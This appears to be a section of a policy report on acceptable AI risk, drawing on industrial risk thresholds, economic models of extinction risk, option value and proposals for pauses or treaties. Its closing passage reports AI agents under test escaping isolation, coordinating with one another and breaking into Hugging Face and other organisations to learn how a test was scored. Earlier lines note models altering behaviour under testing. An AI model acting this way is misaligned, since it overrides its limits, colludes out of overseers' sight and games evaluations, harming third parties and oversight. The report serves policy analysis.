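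Choosing which futures to consider can also reintroduce probabilities unnoticed. When American officials drew up 15 national emergencies to plan for, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed their view of what abilities they needed. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by including every combination of certain features, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. They admit that another team would have chosen different features, and that giving every scenario equal weight is also a choice.

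Counting successes is especially risky when some failures are permanent. Suppose one policy does very well in 990 futures and leads to extinction in the other 10, while a second policy does fairly well in all 1,000. An analyst who counts the futures in which each policy does better would recommend the first. The 10 futures don't mean a 1% chance of extinction, because she decided how many of each kind to include. To choose between the policies, she has to judge how likely those 10 are, or decide that she won't accept extinction in any future she considers realistic.

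Planners can partly protect themselves by preparing abilities that would be useful in many emergencies. An official with the legal power to shut down a data centre and a tested way of reaching the people who run it could use both in a crisis nobody had imagined. Those abilities would do little against an AI system that had already copied itself to computers in other countries.

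## How much risk is acceptable

Plans for an AI emergency don't settle how much risk companies may take before one happens. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and aircraft have faced the same question, and many have answered it with a number.

### Limits in other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained its limits on individual and societal risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). *Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person dies from an activity in a given year. *Societal risk* is the chance of a single accident that kills many people. A regulator needs limits on both because an industrial plant beside one farmhouse may put the farmer in great danger without being able to cause a large disaster, while a plant in a city may be able to kill thousands even though each resident's risk is tiny.

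| Limit or guideline | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk of death to a worker, Britain | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Risk of death to a member of the public, Britain | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Risk of death that is "broadly acceptable", Britain | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Accident killing 50 or more people, Britain | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Damage to a reactor's core, United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
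| Large early release of radiation, United States | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Each failure that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely, United States | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |

These limits apply to estimates, and the estimates can be wrong. The world's power reactors have had at least five core meltdowns, three of them at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although the American guideline didn't cover any of those plants when the meltdowns happened.

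The aircraft figure came from the industry's accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the plane's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that a plane had around 100 possible system failures and divided the total among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can confirm such a figure by flying, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single plane. Engineers rely instead on tests of individual parts, backup systems and well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable theory of their systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that moving from everyday reliability to aviation's level takes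 a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a pair of risk thresholds used in many industries. Above the higher one, an activity must stop. Between the two, its owners must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They have to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a new valve costs $20 million and would save one life in expectation, which the regulator values at $10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve, but a regulator who considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is at least three times the benefit would require it. Critics say the rule is vague and discourages innovation.

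The ALARP principle, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, is a good reason to reject an AI company's argument that it can skip a cheap precaution because its risk is already small. It doesn't settle whether the company may go ahead at all, because that depends on the upper limit of tolerable risk, which nobody has set for AGI.

### A yearly limit and a single gamble

A one-off risk has no natural yearly rate, so anyone can make it look acceptable under a yearly limit by dividing it by enough years. The British limit for members of the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. Suppose that switching on the first AGI carries a one-off 1% chance of killing everyone. Spread over a century, this risk exactly meets the limit. But the whole risk falls in the first year, when it is 100 times the limit.

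The limit also assumes that few people face a risk close to it. If everyone on Earth faced an independent 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, about 800,000 people would die each year. Regulators can tolerate such a risk for a few people living near a plant because the expected number of deaths is small.

The societal limits were set for accidents far smaller than extinction. Britain's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the acceptable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths is about 1 in 800 billion a year. Under a Dutch guideline for chemical plants, the acceptable frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, which would make the limit for extinction far lower still. Someone could therefore use British figures to defend a limit for AGI of 1 in 10,000 a year or one 80 million times stricter. The officials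 who chose those figures were thinking about factories, where people can learn from an accident and tighten the limit.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a model that raises criminals' chance of causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is something a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, that obliges its developer to add safeguards.

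The risk from a model depends on what it can do, who can use it, and what safeguards are in place. A company that looks only at what a model could do may restrict it too much, because this ignores how likely that is to happen. It may also set its thresholds for hacking and biology at very different levels of risk without noticing.

Developers still prefer capability thresholds because they can test them. A company can give a model hacking tasks and count how many it solves, but to estimate risk it also needs to know the number of attackers, their skill and the strength of the defences. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose safety frameworks use capability thresholds. Governments have used the amount of computing that went into training, which is even easier to measure. European law presumes that a general-purpose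 model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute useful for choosing which models to examine, but much too crude for deciding whether a model is safe.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help choose the capability thresholds. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a deadly biological attack, and estimates that five groups a year would attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 2 in 100,000. The company would look for the level of biological skill at which a model gives that much help, and require safeguards at that level. The example shows why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions but not determine them. No experiment could detect such a small change in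 the chance of success, and the estimate of five groups could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

If a company sets a risk limit in advance, it is harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

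The European Union has so far let companies set their own limits. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must say in advance how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and they may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. If they find a risk unacceptable, they may not proceed with developing or releasing the model until they have reduced the risk.

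The code sets no risk limit equivalent to 1 in 10,000 a year, so two companies could follow it faithfully and accept very different risks. It does require each company to write down and justify its criteria, which gives regulators something to challenge.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, would reach the "critical" level of hacking ability (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves this level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. While still unsure, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused internal work that did not meet them. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level.

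The rule OpenAI followed in August places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Suppose 10 of 100 new models have a dangerous capability. Tests correctly identify 6 of the dangerous models and 60 of the safe ones, but give ambiguous results for the other 34, of which 4 are dangerous. A company that acts only on proof of danger restricts 6 models and misses 4 dangerous ones. A company that restricts every model it can't clear misses none, but also restricts 30 safe ones.

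In this example, an ambiguous model has about a 12% chance of being dangerous, so the stricter rule is worth following if missing a dangerous model is more than 7.5 times as bad as restricting a safe one. That seems likely if the restriction is a few weeks of better security, but it is less obvious if the model would never be released.

Saying that a company "cannot rule out" a capability also implies a probability threshold, even if nobody states one. By Cromwell's rule, the phrase is literally true of every model, so the company's staff must mean that the probability is above some level they consider too high. Outsiders can't tell whether that level is 20% or 0.1%, and the company could raise it when a rival was about to release a better model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that whoever makes such a decision record what they don't understand about the system and whether it matters. Such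 a record would show outsiders what kept OpenAI from ruling out the capability, but not how much doubt it would tolerate.

OpenAI's announcement was about what Astra could do, not how likely it was to cause a disaster. After confirming the capability, the company had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. A "cannot rule out" standard is a poor guide to that judgment because no safeguard is perfect.

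### What "very low" means

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk that its models will do harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In the system cards it published with its models in 2026, it first rated this risk "very low" and later "low". Readers can tell from the change that Anthropic thought the risk had grown, but not by how much.

Other organisations attach different numbers to similar words. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything from 0 to 10%. In European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. If Anthropic's "very low" had the first meaning, it could include a terrifying 10% risk. The second would be much more reassuring, although even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. What counts as "low" also depends on the harm. Anthropic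 could use the word for a 5% chance of some damaged files, but using it for a 5% chance of extinction would be absurd.

The ratings imply an order but no particular probability. Anthropic released the models, so it presumably didn't believe that any of them had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. That is only a loose upper limit, and it assumes that Anthropic wouldn't accept such a risk, which is part of what outsiders want to know. The ratings are compatible with Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% for the next decade, which was mostly about future systems.

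Anthropic could make ratings such as "low" more informative by publishing the probability range, harm and period that each one covers. Readers would then know whether ten "low" ratings add up to a large risk. If "low" means 1 in 100,000 per model, ten models carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000. If it means 1%, the combined risk is nearly 10%.

### The price of faster growth

People accept the risks of reactors and aircraft because they want electricity and travel. Some economists have asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits AI might bring.

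Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. For the average American, he values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. In symbols, they should continue as long as

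δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where δ is the yearly risk, *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the outset and they should never start.

How long people should run the AI depends on the *curvature of utility*, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value and which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and people should run the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

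Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they first switch the AI on. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

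Infinite wealth adds little to welfare when γ is 2, because welfare then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, death is worth 0, a year of an average American's life today is worth 6, and a year of life with infinite wealth is worth 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, a 1 in 7 chance of extinction would cancel the gain from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the break-even risk falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

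Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because a second century of life doesn't lose value the way a second million dollars does. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 years to 200, and people would accept a risk of more than 25% even with γ at 3. Giving more weight to the future can raise the figure further. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare and doesn't discount the future would then accept any risk below 50%. Many readers will see this as an objection to adding up welfare that way. Jones warns that his planner is indifferent between a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people consider extinction much worse.

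In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) address a similar question and find a far lower acceptable risk. Their baseline assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and the curvature of utility is 1.5. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but came later, the planner should accept AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left. Changing only the curvature raises the 0.28% limit to 45% at a curvature of 1 and lowers it to about 0.001% at a curvature of 2.

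At a curvature of 2, Jones would accept a risk of 4.9% and Growiec and Prettner about 0.001%, even though the latter assume that AI brings faster growth. Most of the gap comes from where each model sets the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones's figures put it at a seventh of what an average American consumes today. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which for an American would put it at around a dollar a year. On that assumption, life today is already almost as good as it could ever be, so AI can add hardly anything. If the level were a hundredth of today's consumption, their formula would give about 6% instead of 0.28%. A government that adopted either figure as a limit would be relying on a guess about how poor a person has to be before life is worthless, not on a finding about AI.

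The models are more useful for showing what the disagreement depends on. Someone who expects AI mainly to make rich people richer should tolerate very little risk, while someone who expects it to cure most diseases can reasonably tolerate more, if she is right that the cures would come and that there is no safer way to get them.

Someone who would accept a large risk to get AI may still be willing to give up a lot to reduce that risk. With a curvature of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative was to do without AI. Yet she would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build the AI. He sets the chance of extinction at 1% over ten years and assumes that enough spending could eliminate half of it.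 Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. If lives are valued at $10 million each and future generations at nothing, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. For most of the other values he tries, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of GDP, but the amount falls to zero where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

### Who may accept the risk

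In these models a single planner chooses for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect that in reality a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide, and that they are probably unusually willing to gamble. They may also feel forced to gamble because their rivals will. Jones's model suggests that rich and poor people might also disagree, because the poor have more to gain from growth and so might rationally accept a risk that the rich would refuse.

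*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to a dangerous operation that could give a patient many more years of healthy life. The comparison gives due weight to people who are old or ill, who are often left out of discussions of extinction. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and this operation has eight billion patients who would want different things. Suppose success would add 40 years to everyone's life. A woman with 5 years left would increase her expected lifespan by accepting any risk of immediate death below 89%. For a child with 80 years left, the limit is 33%. Both must undergo the operation if anyone does, and the child is too young to consent.

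People tolerate much more risk when they consent to it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them, such as running power plants. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected among the conditions that can make a risk acceptable, separately from its size.

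Nobody could live by a rule against imposing any risk without consent, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that we may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The pedestrian benefits from ambulances and deliveries, she may also drive, and the law makes careless drivers compensate their victims. AGI could meet part of this condition if everyone shared in its benefits, but nobody could be compensated after human extinction. At present, a farmer in Malawi has no assurance of a share, no way to opt out and no vote on what companies in California do.

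An elected government has a better claim than a company to accept a risk for its own citizens, who can question it and vote it out. That claim does not extend to foreigners. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout from its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court told France to avoid spreading fallout over their territory while it considered the case. France kept testing for another year, then promised to stop atmospheric tests, and the court closed the case without ruling on whether the tests had been lawful.

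The people who would benefit from AGI haven't consented to a ban either. A man who dies of cancer during a ten-year delay might have lived if the companies had gone ahead. The economic models give his death the same weight as a death caused by an AI system. Many people would say that a company that kills someone commits a more serious wrong than a government that delays a cure. If they are right, the acceptable risk is lower than the models imply, even for someone who accepts every number in them.

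## Acting now or waiting for evidence

That man could die because of a delay, but the delay could also give people time to find out how dangerous AGI is. In the 1970s, economists studying irreversible environmental damage began to work out how much such time is worth.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed choices such as whether to build on wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming, which would be worth $50 million in each of the next two decades. If left uncleared, the forest is worth $10 million this decade. Next decade it will be worth $150 million if one of its plants yields a drug and $10 million if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The government will know which by the end of this decade.

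| Choice | Expected value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Promise now to keep it for good | 10 + (0.5 × 150) + (0.5 × 10) = 90 |
| Keep it for now and decide later | 10 + (0.5 × 150) + (0.5 × 50) = 110 |

An analyst who compared only the first two rows would clear the forest. Waiting is better because the government can keep the forest if the drug is found and clear it if not. Waiting is worth $10 million more than the better of the other two choices, and this gain is called quasi-option value (OECD, *Quasi-option value*). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had overlooked it by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average.

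Fisher also explains that waiting has value only if the government learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. If it will never find out about the plants, keeping the forest is worth at most $90 million, and it should clear the land now. This is a problem for the argument that governments should wait for evidence because nobody can ever know the risk from AGI. If the evidence will never come, governments can't justify waiting by what they would learn.

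### Irreversible on both sides

In the forest example, only clearing is irreversible. Climate policy is harder, as the OECD points out, because people can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, and they can't reverse the warming caused by not cutting them. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* calls these "sunk costs", which are a reason to delay regulation, and "sunk benefits", which are a reason to regulate sooner.

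With AGI, as with climate change, both waiting and acting can have irreversible effects. Extinction is irreversible, and so is releasing a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But slowing AGI could also delay cures, and the deaths of patients who needed them would be irreversible too. Rules can also remain after the reasons for them are gone, because the staff hired to enforce them want to keep their jobs, and companies that have paid to comply may lobby to keep rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

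Both sides can therefore use the argument for waiting. A company that wants to wait for evidence usually means that governments should delay rules while it keeps building, whereas its critics mean that the company should delay building. Most rules are easier to reverse than a catastrophe, since a parliament can repeal a law, and this favours the critics. It favours them much less if the rule creates a world authority that can prevent its own abolition.

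### When waiting wins

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will cause a loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 6 would prevent that loss. The government pays 6 if it acts now and has an expected loss of 10 if it never acts.

It could also wait for a clear warning. If AGI is safe, no warning comes and the government pays nothing. If AGI is dangerous, there is a chance *q* that a warning comes in time, in which case the government pays 6. Otherwise it loses 100. The expected cost of waiting is

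0.1 × [6*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 10 − 9.4*q*

This is less than 6 only if *q* is above 4/9.4, or about 43%. The more likely the danger, the more reliable the warning has to be:

| Chance that AGI is dangerous | Waiting beats acting now if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 7% | 15% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 94% |

If the chance of danger is 5%, the precaution costs more than the expected loss, so the government shouldn't buy it in advance even if it expects no warning. The size of the loss also matters. If the loss is 1,000 and the chance of danger is 10%, waiting is better only if *q* is above 95%.

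The example leaves out some disadvantages of waiting. If 20% of safe technologies also set off a false alarm, the government will sometimes pay for a precaution it doesn't need, and *q* has to be above 54%, rather than 43%, for waiting to be the better choice. If the precaution costs 20 by the time the danger is clear, because the whole economy then depends on AI, *q* has to be above 50%. Researchers may also find a cheaper precaution while the government waits, but halving the later cost to 3 only lowers the required *q* from 43% to 41%, because most of the cost of waiting comes from the cases where no warning arrives.

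### How likely is a warning in time?

A warning about AGI is useful only if evidence appears early enough, the people in charge recognise it, and they manage to respond. If each of these has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, *q* is 34% and the government in the example should act now, but if each has an 80% chance, *q* is 51% and it should wait.

People disagree most about whether the evidence will appear early enough. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually can expect dangerous systems to have many small failures before a disastrous one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that AI systems may take over AI research and produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. That would leave little time between the first worrying results and a system nobody could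 stop.

The evidence may also be hard to interpret. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AI models can alter their behaviour to suit their setting, which makes safety tests harder to trust. Even a real incident may change few minds. If an incident is twice as likely in a world where AGI is dangerous as in one where it is not, it should raise someone's credence in the danger only from 10% to 18%. A sceptic who started at 1% would end at 2% and see no reason for a new law.

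Institutions also need time to prepare. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. In a small pilot study, they judged that without preparation, governments could rarely use the abilities they would need in an AI crisis fast enough. They judged the gap to be worst for loss of control and seizures of power. For biological and cyber attacks, governments could rely partly on existing institutions.

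*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers.

An example of the first mistake would be a law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so the law would gradually stop covering the models it was meant for. A parliament can reduce the harm from such mistakes by giving the law an expiry date or letting a regulator adjust the threshold, but it has no comparable way to reduce the harm from acting too late.

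### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be slow. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that it should sometimes be faster than if there were nothing to learn. They disagree because they assume different sources of evidence.

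In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every part of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but every year without one makes it seem less likely that one will happen.

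Their illustration starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each industry is one to five times its output. By Bayes' theorem, 20 years without a disaster lower that chance to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. The least dangerous industries should adopt the technology first, with the others following as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

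Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. In the version published in 2024, they limit the argument for slower adoption to cases where the damage is large. They also argue that companies left to themselves will adopt too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage. One remedy they consider is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

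All this assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, and Gans builds his model on that possibility. In it, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 25% chance that it also does damage of 4. On average the two cancel out, so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would be indifferent between allowing it and not. Now suppose a full rollout would reveal any harm, and she could then withdraw the technology. She breaks even on average in the first period, and in the second she has a 75% chance of a benefit of 1 with no damage. She should therefore allow the rollout at once, even if the chance of harm is 30%, because she would then lose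 0.2 on average in the first period and gain 0.7 in the second.

If she can't withdraw the technology, a full rollout at a 25% chance of harm gains nothing on average, since she would learn about the damage and have to live with it. Her best choice is to allow AI in half the economy and extend it to the rest if no harm appears, which gains about 0.19. Gans summarises how the chance to learn should change the speed of adoption:

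| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or the same for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory, or just with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An "optimist" here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything more. Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and hacking. His assumption is often reasonable for these harms, because researchers can't find out in a laboratory how millions of pupils or voters will respond to a new product. It is a bad assumption for extinction, because if the first clear sign of harm is extinction itself, nobody will be alive to use the evidence.

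But people can still learn about AGI by using weaker systems, provided those systems fail in similar ways. Someone who accepts both models could therefore favour releasing today's AI widely, to see what goes wrong, while going slowly in training much more capable systems. She would have to check that revenue from today's products wasn't funding a faster race to build the next ones.

### Between doing nothing and a halt

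A government that is unsure whether to act now can pay to make the warning more reliable. In the example with a loss of 100, waiting costs 6.24 when *q* is 40%, so acting now is slightly better. If research and monitoring cost 0.5 and raise *q* to 60%, the total cost of waiting falls to 4.86, and waiting becomes better than acting now. The research has to answer a question that would change the decision, such as whether AI systems hide their abilities in tests, and the government has to be ready to use the result.

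Other measures are worth taking even if the risk from AGI is negligible. Better computer security protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as from AI agents. Gans suggests keeping a library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could later expose AI-made forgeries. He also wants governments to fund kinds of AI that companies are neglecting, because by the time the dominant kind proves harmful, it may be too far ahead for anyone to switch. Something similar happened with nuclear reactors when military needs shaped their design and safer designs fell behind.

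Stronger measures can be made conditional on specified evidence. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer or government says in advance what it will do if a particular event occurs. The capability thresholds that AI companies have adopted work this way. Nobody has to predict when a model will cross a threshold, and sceptics can agree to the commitment because they don't expect to have to act on it. In the example, the commitment raises *q* by settling the response before the warning arrives, though it can't make the warning arrive sooner.

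Mengesha and colleagues list several ways such commitments fail. Developers set their thresholds at very different levels, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether a model has crossed one. People who agreed on a rule can disagree about whether the evidence meets it, as has happened in climate negotiations. And a company under pressure from rivals may abandon its promise. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to check and enforce the commitments, and to prepare their own responses well before anyone crosses a threshold.

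Enforcement requires a law, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws based on risks that nobody can measure. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have long regulated in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson thinks this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law.

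Tokson argues that the experts' estimates rest on precedents. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, existing systems often do things their makers didn't intend, and capable species have wiped out less capable ones. He would use such precedents to estimate a probability for each step, then multiply the probabilities. As Carlsmith's premises showed, this makes the guesses explicit but doesn't make them reliable. Tokson also says that most AI experts gave extinction or something like it at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, that was true for only one of the three wordings of the question.

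Tokson's legal argument doesn't depend on the 10%. It shows that uncertainty alone doesn't rule out regulation, though he allows that a particular rule may still be a mistake if it would sacrifice benefits greater than the harm it prevents. To justify strong precautions, he relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case, which has its usual problems here. His legal argument is enough to justify the modest law he had in mind, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

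### The case for a halt by treaty

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe modest laws are not enough. They think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values, and that developers are not on course to find out in time. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be far greater than the risk any other industry is allowed to take.

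One proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using the AI they already have. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor any above 10²². Some models released by 2025 had already exceeded the upper limit. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let developers get around a limit on computing. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

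Scher and colleagues think that countries could verify compliance with the treaty because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. They admit that the treaty would give up useful technology and the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, cost industry a lot of money and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They prefer this to racing to superintelligence, but acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

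They argue against waiting because a halt may become impossible. If chips spread, suppliers multiply and better algorithms let people train dangerous models on less hardware, inspectors will no longer be able to find everyone breaking the rules. Option value is then a reason to act early, because delay destroys the option of a halt.

A government can accept this point without supporting the halt. Tracking where AI chips go would cost much less than banning large training runs, and would let countries agree on a ban later if the evidence justified one. Scher and colleagues describe their plan as one countries could build up in stages. An opponent might fear that each stage makes the next harder to resist, and could reasonably ask for a rule that ends the monitoring if the evidence is reassuring.

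### The case that restriction raises risk

Restrictions on AI could increase existential risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, if they constrained only careful developers. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of building AGI first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the other 20% chance, with a 15% risk if it builds AGI first.

| Policy | Overall risk |
|---|---|
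| No pause | (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 15%) = 7% |
| The careful company pauses, halves its own risk and loses half its chance of being first | (0.4 × 2.5%) + (0.6 × 15%) = 10% |
| Both pause and both halve their risks | (0.8 × 2.5%) + (0.2 × 7.5%) = 3.5% |

The careful company makes the world more dangerous by pausing alone, even though it uses the time well. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by one country achieves little. They estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without binding other countries to do the same, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

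Restrictions that bound everyone could also do harm. A ban might push research into secret military projects, where outsiders couldn't inspect it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt, AI could advance very suddenly once the halt ended, leaving less time to notice problems than steady progress would have. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that also limits chips and research, but it would need more intrusive policing, which increases the danger of concentrated power.

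These are good arguments against particular restrictions, and they mean that anyone proposing one has to say whom it would bind and what the others would do in the meantime. They don't show that leaving AI unrestricted is safer, because the table includes an assumed 7% risk if nobody pauses.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The table shows why a careful company might want such an exception. But with the exception, clear evidence of danger is no longer enough to trigger a pause, and the exception is most likely to apply when the race is close.

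The evidence arrived that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

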